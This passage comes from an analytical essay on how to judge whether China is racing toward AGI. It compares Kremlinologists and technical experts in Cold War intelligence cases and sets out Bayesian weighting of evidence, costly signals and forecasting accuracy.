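Beijing may also react more to American technology than to American talk. The USCC repeats a popular story that China had its "Sputnik moment" in May 2017, when Google's AlphaGo program beat the top Chinese player of the board game Go, two months before the State Council issued its AI plan. A plan of that rank takes longer than two months to prepare, so that match is unlikely to have prompted it. But AlphaGo had already beaten a South Korean champion in March 2016, before the race narrative took hold in Washington. If AlphaGo's wins could help persuade Chinese officials that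 they were falling behind, a much more capable American model could do the same, even if nobody in Washington called it a race.

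## Cold War precedents: Kremlinologists and weapons scientists

For more than four decades, American officials had to judge what Soviet leaders wanted, and they relied on two kinds of expert who resemble those now arguing about China. Kremlinologists inferred Soviet aims from speeches, doctrine, Russian history and the habits of particular leaders. Scientists, engineers and military analysts worked from uranium supplies, weapons tests, photographs and factory output. American and Soviet records have since become public, so historians can check many of these judgments, which nobody can yet do for China.

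### The first Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949, sooner than almost anyone in Washington had expected. In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, Gordin describes each American forecast as combining a judgment about how hard a bomb was to make with a judgment about how capable the Soviets were.

| Forecaster | When | Time to a Soviet bomb | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
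| Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed wartime American science | autumn 1944 | three or four years | 1947–48 |
| General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years | 1960–65 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | five years | 1951 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | 1948 | at least four years | 1952 or later |
| CIA | July 1948 | most probably five years | mid-1953 |

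Bush and Conant came closest and were the only ones in the table to guess too early. According to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, they wrote that the Soviets *could* build a bomb in three or four years, while arguing for sharing atomic science under an international body. Their figure was a warning about what was possible, so it isn't quite comparable with the CIA's "most probable" date.

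Groves knew more about the American project than anyone, yet his forecasts of when the Soviet Union would build an atomic bomb were the least accurate. He gave three different ranges in three months of 1945, and the last was the longest. Unlike most other forecasters, he knew the secret that a trust he ran controlled 97% of the world's known uranium. He also had a low opinion of Soviet engineers. Many physicists had met their Soviet colleagues between the wars and thought them as good as the scientists at Los Alamos. So part of the physicists' advantage was knowledge of people, which is closer to a Kremlinologist's expertise than to physics.

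Physicists weren't reliably better, though. Compton added that he wouldn't be surprised if the Soviets had no bomb before 1970. In 1948 Robert Oppenheimer, who had led Los Alamos, thought they wouldn't have one "for a long time to come", and he later admitted this was a bad guess.

The CIA's analysts were also technical people, according to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005). They were nuclear physicists and engineers, many from the Manhattan Project. In October 1946 the agency expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 it thought mid-1953 was the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest, an estimate Steury calls more precise but less accurate. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the first Soviet test, found that analysts repeated the 1953 date on September 20, 1949, three weeks after the explosion.

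The analysts had relied on prewar geological surveys, which indicated that the Soviets had little good uranium ore. They also believed that export controls were keeping equipment out. They discounted better evidence from a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany. From late 1946, the source reported that the plant was making very pure calcium, which is useful for extracting uranium metal. The plant was soon shipping 30 tons a month, when the United States made three to five tons a year. So much calcium of that purity had no non-nuclear use, and it would have been enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts decided that the Soviets couldn't have that much ore. Steury suggests that people trained on hard scientific data may not have known what to do with reports from spies.

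They also estimated how long the Soviet bomb project would take from how long the American one had taken. This was a technical form of mirror imaging, and it left out German scientists, Soviet espionage and the great advantage of knowing that a bomb would work.

Later evidence showed that the Soviets had been mining usable ore in the Urals, and that their spies had saved them a year or two. Gordin thinks Groves was right about the obstacles, because the uranium shortage and the damage to industry slowed the project most. But Groves hadn't allowed for Stalin, who could divert resources from the civilian economy, strip factories from Eastern Europe and use terror to speed up everything except the physics. The physicists' short forecasts were therefore partly right by luck.

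Kremlinologists seem to have done no better than the CIA, though they should have been able to tell Groves about Stalin. Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010) reports that many of them in 1948 expected a bomb in five to ten years, but the blog post doesn't name them. Two reviewers in Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable Nuclear Spies* blame the failure on officials who shut outside scientists out of government after the war. That is plausible for Bethe and Seitz, but Compton's guess suggests that it also mattered which scientists officials asked.

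### Kennan, Bohlen and Nitze on NSC-68

Once the Soviets had a bomb, the harder problem was predicting what they would do with it. The Soviet test helped prompt NSC-68, a secret report of April 1950 that called for massive military spending. Its main author was Paul Nitze, a former investment banker who had surveyed the damage at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He had just replaced George Kennan as the State Department's head of policy planning, and was neither a Kremlinologist nor a weapons scientist.

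Nitze and his colleagues wrote that the Soviet Union was driven by a "new fanatic faith" and sought to impose its authority on the rest of the world. They projected that the Soviets would have 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954 and might then be tempted to launch a surprise attack. In this argument, Soviet aims were already unlimited, so the number of bombs largely determined when the danger would come.

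Kennan and Charles Bohlen, diplomats who spoke Russian and had served in Moscow, disagreed. Both saw the Soviet Union as a threat, and Kennan had done as much as anyone to warn Washington about it in 1946. But he thought the threat was mainly political, and wrote in February 1950 that the Soviet bomb added nothing fundamentally new. Commenting on a draft of NSC-68, Bohlen objected that world domination was too simple a description of Soviet aims. He thought the Kremlin cared most about keeping power at home, and would expand abroad only as far as it could without seriously risking that power. On that view, it wouldn't risk everything on a surprise attack just because it had enough bombs.

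North Korea invaded the South that June. The invasion seemed to vindicate Nitze, and American military spending more than tripled. Evidence from Soviet archives partly supports both views. Burr, citing the Russian scholar Evgueni Bajanov, writes that having the bomb emboldened Stalin to support the invasion, much as Nitze might have predicted. But Stalin left the ground fighting to others and avoided an open war with America, as Bohlen would have expected.

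Nitze's estimates were too high. NSC-68 projected that the Soviets would have 25 to 45 atomic bombs by mid-1951, but at the end of that year they had only a handful they could deliver, and they didn't produce bombs in quantity until 1953.

The CIA office that had missed the Soviet bomb was better at judging Soviet intentions. Steury quotes an agency historian who found that, in the late 1940s, the office most consistently reported that Soviet moves, however menacing, were unlikely to lead to an attack on the West. Later research has confirmed that judgment. The China specialists who underestimated Chinese AI in 2023 could therefore still be right about what Beijing wants, though the CIA's record doesn't show that they are.

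### Missiles in Cuba

In 1962 the experts on Soviet behaviour again reached the milder conclusion, and this time they were wrong. John McCone, the director of the CIA, was an engineer and businessman who had chaired the Atomic Energy Commission. On August 29 a U-2 spy plane photographed sites for surface-to-air missiles in Cuba. McCone thought such expensive air defences made sense only if they were there to hide something. The U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note* on his cables quotes one he sent from his honeymoon in France on September 10, in which he suggested that their purpose was "ensuring secrecy of some offensive capability".

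The agency's analysts answered that Moscow wouldn't take the risk. On September 19 they issued a formal estimate, written by a board that Sherman Kent chaired and quoted at length in his *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964). The board thought the Soviets were arming Cuba to protect Fidel Castro's government and judged that nuclear missiles there would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date". It based this judgment on the caution Soviet leaders had shown in earlier crises and on its belief that they knew how angrily Americans would react.

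The government's leading Kremlinologists probably agreed. Holland (2005), in *The “Photo Gap” that Delayed Discovery of Missiles*, reports Kent's later remark that if McCone had been in Washington to press his case, Bohlen, Kennan, Llewellyn Thompson and Foy Kohler would all have opposed him. A U-2 photographed the missiles on October 14.

McCone combined a count of weapons with a guess about a leader's motives, so the episode was not simply a victory for someone who looked at hardware over people who studied Russians. The Soviets had already sent the same air-defence missile to other friendly countries, so its arrival in Cuba was weak evidence of anything unusual. McCone had also begun to suspect nuclear missiles before the U-2 took its photographs. *Memorandum prepared by McCone, October 31*, his own record of events, dates his first warning to August 10. According to Holland, McCone argued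 later that month that the Soviets were behind in nuclear missiles and knew it, so Nikita Khrushchev would probably try to close the gap. His colleagues had some reason to discount this guess, since he also suggested faking an attack on the American base at Guantánamo as an excuse to overthrow Castro.

Kent defended the estimate vigorously. Out of thousands of reports from Cuba, he thought only two or three should have made the analysts reconsider, and none of those had arrived by September 19. He was impatient with critics who told him to think like a Russian communist, because his experts already tried to. Knowing a government's doctrine thoroughly is also different from knowing what its leader will do. Kent described an intelligence service that had set up a mock Kremlin, staffed partly by former communists, which produced impeccable Marxist answers to which Stalin or Khrushchev "would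 not have given the time of day".

Kent thought his board had failed because Khrushchev made a mistake no estimator could have foreseen. He even claimed that events had validated the estimate "in a way", since Khrushchev had misjudged the Americans. This is a poor defence, because the board's job was to predict what Khrushchev would do, however unwise. The board had assumed that he saw the risks as it did. This was mirror imaging, an error its members knew about and were trying to avoid. Smith (2007) concludes in *The Perils of Analysis* that being aware of mental traps isn't enough.

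The confident estimate also made it harder to collect evidence that would have refuted it. On September 10 the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, and the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, had restricted flights over Cuba because they feared losing a plane would cause an international crisis. According to Holland, the CIA's acting director couldn't get the decision reversed, especially once his own agency had said missiles were unlikely. Missile equipment reached the area around San Cristóbal on September 17 and 18, but Washington didn't spot it for almost a month.

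A Kremlinologist was much more useful once America had found the missiles. Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, knew Khrushchev personally and sat on the committee that advised President Kennedy. On October 26 Khrushchev sent a letter implying he would withdraw the missiles if America promised not to invade Cuba. The next morning he also demanded that America remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Thompson told Kennedy that Khrushchev might still accept the first terms, because he could then say he had saved Cuba. That evening, as the National Security Archive recounts, Kennedy wrote back accepting those terms.

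Thompson may not have been the first to suggest this. Early accounts credited the president's brother Robert, and History News Network describes a long dispute over the credit. President Kennedy also secretly promised to remove the Jupiters, although Thompson had argued in the committee against trading them. Thompson's reading of Khrushchev fits what happened, but we can't tell from the outcome whether the promise not to invade would have been enough by itself.

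Both kinds of expert missed the more dangerous fact that Soviet forces in Cuba also had short-range nuclear weapons for use against an invasion. *Defensive, Not Aggressive* (Cockburn, 2021) cites the historian Serhii Plokhy's account of how Moscow had delegated the authority to launch them. American intelligence never confirmed during the crisis that there were nuclear warheads on the island.

### Team B

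In 1976 a specialist on Russia took the more alarming view. CIA director George H. W. Bush let teams of outsiders examine the same secret intelligence as the agency's analysts and write competing assessments. Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, led the team on Soviet objectives, which became known as Team B. Its advisers included Nitze and Kohler. Kohler was one of the four Kremlinologists who Kent thought would have dismissed McCone's warning.

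In its report, declassified as CIA's *Intelligence Community Experiment in Competitive Analysis* (1976), the team accused the agency of mirror imaging. CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* sets out the charge that the agency's analysts had assumed Soviet leaders were as appalled by nuclear war as American leaders were, and so mainly wanted to prevent one. Pipes and his colleagues thought Soviet leaders wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war. They based this on Soviet military writing, Russian history, and the range of weapons Moscow was building.

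The charge had some basis, since Soviet officers did write about nuclear war as something they might have to fight, and American theories of deterrence were a poor guide to their thinking. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) still praises Team B for warning analysts not to ignore Soviet culture and politics when interpreting data.

But the team was badly wrong about weapons, which outsiders could eventually count. It expected the Soviets to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, and they had about 235. It found no evidence that the Soviets had deployed a way of detecting submarines without using sound, but suggested that they might have done so anyway. Hardly any discovery could have reassured a team that reasoned this way. The encyclopedia article *Team B* quotes the scholar Raymond Garthoff, who wrote that "virtually all of Team B's criticisms"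 had proved wrong. It also quotes the team's description of the Soviet Union as having "a large and expanding Gross National Product", when the country's economic growth was slowing.

Later research has also undermined the team's larger fear, that Moscow was seeking the ability to destroy America's missiles in a first strike. Podvig, in *The window of vulnerability that wasn't* (2008), judges that such an attack would have had a highly uncertain outcome, and that even a theoretical ability to carry it out probably wouldn't have brought Moscow any political gains.

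It would be unfair to blame all this on Pipes's knowledge of Russia. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported criticism that the team represented only one segment of opinion and spent much of its effort attacking much older estimates when it was supposed to produce alternatives to those of 1976. A team of Russia historians with more varied views might have written a very different report.

Pipes defended the exercise ten years later in *Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth*. He pointed out that American thinking had changed so much that an official asked about victory in a nuclear war could answer that anyone in his position who didn't prepare to prevail deserved to be impeached. The example also works against Pipes, because if an American official could talk about prevailing without wanting a war, so could Soviet officers.

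An analyst who corrects for mirror imaging recognizes that a rival may think differently, but still has to find out how. Pipes's team had good reason to doubt that Soviet leaders reasoned like Americans, but it needed separate evidence that they were more willing to fight a nuclear war. Much of the evidence it offered came from what Soviet officers had written for one another about how to win such a war.

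### What leaders and intelligence agencies notice

Political scientists have studied more systematically how governments judge each other's aims. Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) compares how leaders and intelligence agencies judged another country's intentions in three periods. Its summary lists the Carter administration's view of the Soviet Union as détente collapsed, the Reagan administration's as the Cold War ended, and Britain's view of Nazi Germany before the Second World War. The book draws on 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports.

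Keren Yarhi-Milo found that leaders relied on their own theories and on vivid information, especially from face-to-face meetings, while intelligence analysts concentrated on military capability. In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*, she adds that leaders often ignored their own experts. According to the abstract of her Stanford talk, policymakers sometimes overlooked costly signals in favour of less costly but more personal ones.

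The CIA's Cuba estimate doesn't fit this pattern well, since it relied more on past Soviet behaviour than on a count of weapons. But it was a forecast of one decision, while Yarhi-Milo studied judgments about long-term aims. Her findings suggest that an American president will give more weight to an hour with Xi Jinping than to any translated plan. Intelligence agencies would tend to look at China's chips and data centres. Both could easily underrate a costly signal such as Beijing's decision to hold back imports of Nvidia chips.

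### Expertise and alarm

The Cold War cases don't support the idea that knowing a country well makes people calmer about it. Bohlen and Kennan took the milder view of Soviet aims in 1950, and later evidence has mostly supported them. Experts on the Soviet Union also took the milder view of Cuba, but they were badly wrong. Pipes knew Russian history better than almost anyone at the CIA, yet he reached a more alarming conclusion than its analysts. Technical knowledge didn't reliably make people more alarmed either. Groves was the most complacent of the forecasters, though he understood bomb-making better than any of the others.

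Several of these experts gave too much weight to the part of the problem they knew best. Groves had built factories and thought the difficulty of building them would hold the Soviets back. Kent's board knew Soviet diplomatic precedent and expected Khrushchev to follow it. A technologist who knows how much chips matter, or a China specialist who has studied the five-year plans, could make a similar mistake.

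The two kinds of knowledge were most useful together. In October 1962 photographs showed that Soviet missiles were in Cuba, so Thompson could concentrate on what Khrushchev might accept. In 1949 nobody combined the evidence of calcium from Bitterfeld with an understanding of how far Stalin would go to get a bomb.

Most of these cases, however, became famous because somebody was wrong. Kent wrote that formal estimates had been right in hundreds of cases, few of which anyone remembers. These four episodes therefore don't show how often each kind of expert succeeds.

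### Where the comparison fails

American control of uranium in the 1940s is probably the closest parallel to today's controls on chips. It slowed the Soviet project, but analysts who relied too heavily on it expected the bomb almost four years later than it came. The comparison between the bomb and AGI is much weaker in other respects.

In 1945, Americans were forecasting when the Soviet Union would build a weapon that the United States already had. Even so, Gordin shows that people who predicted a Soviet bomb in "five years" could mean a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile, and some were still saying "five years" in 1949. AGI has no agreed definition and no working example, so the same confusion is harder to avoid. Soviet leaders also knew that a bomb would work, while China's leaders can't be sure that AGI will, and a large part of the dispute is about whether they believe it will.

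A nuclear test also leaves traces. On September 3, 1949, an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive debris on its filters. This was the 112th alert from the American detection system, and Burr notes that natural events such as earthquakes had caused the other 111. After further flights and laboratory work, scientists could identify the type of bomb and date the test to within a few days. No instrument could do the same for AGI, and experts might disagree for years about whether a particular system qualified.

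Analysts of China's AI also have nothing like missiles to count. In 1961 satellite photographs helped to end years of argument about Soviet long-range missiles by showing that there were very few. Analysts can photograph data centres, but the pictures don't show what a company uses them for. In a study of nuclear intelligence, Houghton distinguishes counting tanks from scientific intelligence, which means judging what a country's scientists might one day make possible. Judging China's path to AGI is mostly scientific intelligence.

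In some ways the task is easier now. Steury reports that by March 1948, CIA officers in the field said they were learning nothing useful about Soviet science. Chinese labs, by contrast, publish papers and release models that anyone can download and test. This openness helps outsiders judge capabilities more than intentions, and a lab might stop publishing if it came to see its research as decisive.

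Stalin could order a bomb and Khrushchev could order missiles to Cuba, so an analyst who understood the leader could understand many of the country's choices. Companies lead much of China's work on AGI, with their own money and aims. Xi could take control of them, but until he does, even an analyst who understood him perfectly couldn't tell from that alone what DeepSeek will build next.

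## How much each kind of evidence should count

Much of the evidence about China's AI fits more than one explanation, as the Soviet air-defence missiles in Cuba did. Richards Heuer, the CIA officer who warned about mirror imaging, used the term "diagnosticity" for how well a piece of evidence separates competing hypotheses. A doctor can tell from a fever that a patient is ill, for example, but not which illness it is. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of his book, Heuer advised analysts to draw a grid with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and to assess the diagnosticity of each item.

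Xi Jinping's statements that AI is strategically important should count for little as evidence that China is racing to AGI, because a leader who only wanted better factories would make them too.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The likelihood of a piece of evidence under a reading is the chance of seeing that evidence if the reading is true. Dividing its likelihood under one reading by its likelihood under another gives a likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, is then simple:

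new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were, however impressive the evidence looks.

All the numbers in this example are invented. The example uses racing, applications-first, and hedging as the three possible readings of China's intentions. Hedging, a weak form of the dual-track reading, means that Beijing keeps the option of AGI open without giving it priority. An analyst first sees a half-sentence on AGI in a national plan, as happened in March 2026, and later sees the state pool very large stocks of chips, which has not happened.

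| | Racing | Hedging | Applications-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Likelihood of the half-sentence | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Probability after the half-sentence | 11% | 59% | 30% |
| Likelihood of pooled chips | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Probability after both | 46% | 49% | 5% |

For the first update, the analyst multiplies each starting probability by its likelihood, which gives 0.06, 0.32 and 0.16. These add up to 0.54, and the analyst divides each by that total to get the new probabilities. The second update works the same way.

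The half-sentence makes racing less likely, which may surprise people who count mentions of AGI. The analyst assumed that a racing government would probably use a stronger verb than "explore", or keep quiet. Someone who thinks a racing government is as likely to write the half-sentence as a hedging government would use 0.8 for both, and racing then rises to 25%. The disagreement is now about how likely a racing government is to write the half-sentence, and someone who reads Chinese plans for a living can help to settle it.

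Pooled chips are 25 times as likely if China is racing as if it is putting applications first, so they nearly rule out applications-first. They are only five times as likely if China is racing as if it is hedging, so hedging remains slightly more likely than racing.

People can agree on every likelihood and still reach different conclusions. An analyst who started at 60% racing, 30% hedging and 10% applications-first would finish at 78% racing. One who started at 5%, 35% and 60% on the same three views would finish at 19% racing. When technologists and China specialists argue about a document, their disagreement may come from what they believed before they read it.

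The method also goes wrong if an analyst counts the same evidence twice. If a province copies the half-sentence into its own plan and the analyst treats the copy as independent evidence, the estimated probability of hedging rises from 59% to 76%, even though the copy adds no new information about the central government. Chinese officials routinely copy central wording, so this mistake is easy to make.

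### If Beijing would race in secret

The likelihood of 0.5 for pooled chips assumes that outsiders would have a fair chance of noticing them. Another part of Heuer's book, *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, recommends asking whether different assumptions would lead to different conclusions. Suppose, then, that a racing government would hide its clusters so well that outsiders had only a 10% chance of seeing them. Starting from the 11% that followed the half-sentence, the probability of racing becomes:

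| What the analyst sees next | If a race would be fairly open | If a race would be secret |
|---|---|---|
| The state pools chips | 46% | 15% |
| No sign of pooling | 6% | 11% |

If China would keep a racing effort secret, visible pooling would point mostly to hedging, and a lack of visible pooling wouldn't change the probability of racing. So it is inconsistent to argue that China isn't racing because no Manhattan Project is visible, while also arguing that such a project would be invisible. People who suspect a secret project also can't treat the clusters that everyone can see as good evidence for it, since they think the project is hidden.

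But hiding a project can create other evidence. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. If leading Chinese researchers disappeared from public view, an analyst might put the likelihood of that at 0.6 under secret racing, 0.15 under hedging and 0.05 under applications-first. The probability of racing would then rise from 11% to about 39%, even with no visible cluster.

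### Costly signals

Robert Jervis, a political scientist, explained in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970) why some behaviour reveals more than words do. He separated "signals", which a government can send easily whatever it intends, from "indices", behaviour that would take too great a sacrifice to fake or is too basic to the government's character to fake. Scholars now call these cheap talk and costly signals, as Jack Snyder notes in his 2000 profile, *Robert Jervis*. Yarhi-Milo reasons that states with good and bad intentions are equally likely to take an action that requires no sacrifice. Such an action therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it isn't evidence of either intention.

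In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, James Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways to make a signal costly. Leaders can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. Or they can tie their hands by making a public commitment that people at home will punish them for breaking. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) added two more. Instalment costs fall due later, like the upkeep of a foreign base. Reducible costs are paid now, but the sender can recover them by keeping its word. In Quek's experiments, all four made a sender more credible when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when the costs were low.

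The half-sentence in the Five-Year Plan barely constrains anyone, because almost any effort would count as exploring. A deadline would constrain them much more.

An action should count for more as evidence that Beijing wants AGI if it would be a waste for a government that did not. Spending on data centres is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company can recover much of the money from customers whether or not it wants AGI. Taking chips away from Tencent and giving them to DeepSeek for research would be much more revealing, since nobody would pay Beijing back for the business Tencent lost.

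Fearon's theory is about messages that leaders deliberately send to other states. CSET has applied the four mechanisms to AI, counting licensing requirements for algorithms as a sunk cost and tools for tracking chips in data centres as an instalment cost. But China licenses chatbots to control what its public reads, and probably not to reassure Washington. Most of the useful evidence about China is likewise a by-product of policy, so Jervis's term "index" describes it better than "signal".

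People can disagree about what an act shows even when it is costly. Yarhi-Milo cites Jervis's point that observers with different theories see different connections between an act and the character behind it. She adds that hawks tend to explain a reassuring act as economic self-interest. Beijing's limits on imports of Nvidia's H200 chips are the best costly evidence so far that China isn't racing on AI, but a hawk could explain them as protection for Huawei.

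Costly evidence also goes out of date. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses how America could convince its rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to destroy them. One obstacle it identifies is "type shift". In the standard models, a state's character stays fixed, but in reality officials leave office or change their minds, so a signal that was honest when it was sent may later mislead. The same problem affects judgments about China. If the chance that China is racing starts at 6%, as in the table, and a government that isn't racing has a 10% chance of starting each year, then after three years with no new evidence the chance that it is racing is just under a third.

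### Ranking the signals

This ranking lists signals from most to least useful for judging the Chinese state's intentions. It is based on each signal's usual form, so an extreme version of a low-ranked signal could be more useful than an ordinary version of a high-ranked one.

| Signal | Why it ranks where it does | What would make it stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled compute | Few governments would do it unless they wanted frontier AI badly | The state takes chips from paying companies so that one lab can train models |
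| Secrecy around researchers | A race makes it likelier, but companies also guard trade secrets | Leading people at several institutions stop publishing at about the same time |
| Budgets | Every reading predicts large AI budgets | Money that can go only to frontier research, and survives when officials cut applications |
| Exemptions from content rules | They show what the Party will trade for speed, but adoption benefits from speed too | A frontier model reaches the public without the usual political checks |
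| Lab statements | Founders talk about AGI whatever Beijing wants | A lab describes official orders or targets for AGI |
| Slogans | Every reading predicts them | A leader names something that China will give up for AGI |

Recognising pooled compute takes some technical care. Chinese cities plan to link scattered computing centres through shared platforms. Software that lets a hospital rent spare capacity in another city doesn't turn those centres into one machine for training a frontier model, even if a headline calls it pooling. An engineer would want to know how fast the chips can exchange data and whether a single job is using all of them.

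China is already showing some secrecy about AI. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials apparently feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that Washington might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. A government would have both worries about any valuable industry, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. American labs have also become less open about their methods, for commercial reasons. Flyorov had stronger evidence because a whole field stopped publishing at once.

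The existing exemption for AI systems that companies don't offer to the public is almost no help in deciding which reading of China's intentions is right, because a government that wanted only better industrial software would also let its engineers experiment.

Lab statements rank low only because this ranking is about the state. Chinese observers can also confuse companies with the state. Patell and Guest cite a study that found Chinese military researchers, in reacting to AlphaGo, consistently treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

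### ChinaTalk's signs and CSET's watchboard

ChinaTalk gives two signs of a race, centralised resources and a new public tone. A new tone alone commits the government to little, so it should have to meet a strict test. A State Council document that set a date for AGI and named a ministry to deliver it would pass, but *Qiushi*'s warning about human survival would not.

Centralisation would be hard to hide from investors. If officials redirected a large part of Huawei's chip output to one lab, listed companies such as Tencent would have trouble explaining the shortage without hinting at the cause. Analysts could also watch for unusual electricity demand and for engineers moving together to a new employer.

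In 2022 Hannas and colleagues described a prototype "watchboard" to do this kind of watching systematically. One purpose was to prevent overreaction. They compared American fears of Chinese AI to the nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. The watchboard had a database of Chinese scientists and institutions and a list of search terms in Chinese and English. Software ran the terms against academic papers, news and websites and sent alerts to human analysts.

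The team listed about 30 general indicators, including concentrations of compute, larger budgets, "black" (secret) AI programmes, the "disappearance" of important researchers, and statements of intent. Others are less obvious, such as a rise in the breeding of monkeys for brain research.

An American survey of AGI projects had dropped Xiamen University after a programme there ended. In 2021 the team searched and found a new AI institute there, papers on AGI and 93 papers written jointly with Tencent. They concluded that the university was moving back towards AGI research, but admitted finding no "hot" programme.

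Wuhan was the case the team got wrong. One school at Wuhan University had ranked first in China for AI papers in Chinese journals in 2015 and second in 2020. Two brain-research grants to scientists in the city were worth $10.2 million and $2.8 million, while the average grant was about $115,000. The team saw these grants but left them out of its totals as outliers. It also missed the opening of Wuhan's AI computing centre in May 2021. The data was available, but nobody had decided in advance how to interpret an unusual grant.

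The watchboard was designed to find AGI research, and it would need changes before it could measure how much Beijing wants AGI. In a country as large as China, several of the 30 indicators will be active at any time, whichever reading is correct. Analysts would have to write down beforehand how likely each indicator is under racing, hedging and applications-first. They would also have to record what didn't happen, such as another year without pooled chips, because a system that only sends alerts would miss it. They would probably drop some indicators at this stage, such as AI safety research, which a cautious government would fund as readily as a racing one.

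### How accurate experts are

All these likelihoods are expert judgments, and experts have a mixed record. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. He began in the 1980s and followed the results into 2003. The experts typically assigned probabilities to three possible outcomes, such as something rising, falling or staying about the same.

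On average, the experts' forecasts were about as accurate as giving all three outcomes equal chances, and less accurate than simple statistical rules. Events they considered impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time, and more than a quarter of their "sure things" didn't happen. Specialists were hardly more accurate in their own field than well-informed outsiders, although both groups beat undergraduates. Experts who combined many ideas and doubted themselves did better than those who explained everything with one big theory.

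Tetlock later helped identify "superforecasters", generalists with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. In 2022, Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin found that the evidence was weaker than suggested by the common claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to secrets by about 30%. The comparison combined the two groups' forecasts in different ways, which may explain some of the superforecasters' advantage.

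The most relevant comparison began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists about long-term risks, including AI. By 2025, enough of the short-term forecasts could be checked to show that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Both had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and the specialists 8.6%.

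These results are a good reason to distrust anyone who is certain about Beijing, to ask for probabilities, and to check those probabilities against what happens. They also suggest that generalists shouldn't overrule technologists on how fast AI will improve. They don't show who is better at judging intentions, because the forecasters answered questions that events eventually settled, and there is no date by which we will know whether Xi wants AGI. Tetlock's results are also no reason to doubt a China specialist who explains that 攻坚 is an everyday bureaucratic word, because that is a claim about language rather than a forecast.

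Analysts can replace part of the question of what China intends with smaller questions that will get answers, such as whether a central document will set a date for general AI before 2029, or whether a listed Chinese company will report that officials diverted its chips. The answers would show whose understanding of Beijing leads to better predictions, though they wouldn't reveal what Xi thinks.

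### Dividing the work

It would help to ask each kind of expert only about what they know, rather than whether China is racing. China specialists can estimate how likely a phrase, appointment or rule would be under each reading of China's intentions, because they know how often officials use such words and what usually follows. Technologists can judge whether a computing cluster is suitable for training, whether a paper describes real self-improvement, and how soon ordinary agents might amount to AGI. Neither group has special knowledge of how likely each reading is before the evidence is considered. Generalist forecasters could propose those starting probabilities, combine them with the experts' estimates, and check that no evidence is counted twice.

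If officials did move 100,000 chips to one site, an engineer could tell whether the chips formed a single training cluster, and a China specialist could find out which agency gave the order and who lost chips. Both findings affect how likely the move would be under each hypothesis about China's intentions.

The watchboard team that Hannas and colleagues proposed would have been only partly suited to this. Six of its 11 members were to be linguists and one a software engineer. The plan included occasional surveys of outside AI experts, but no dedicated post for an AI researcher or for someone who studies how the Party makes decisions.

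It also matters whether such a team works inside an AGI project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a "Geopolitics Division" within a future American government AGI project to track rivals' progress and plan for crises. Its staff would have good access to technical advice, but the project's budget might depend on their finding that rivals are racing. A team outside the project could publish its likelihoods before the evidence came in, so critics on either side could see which ones it later changed.
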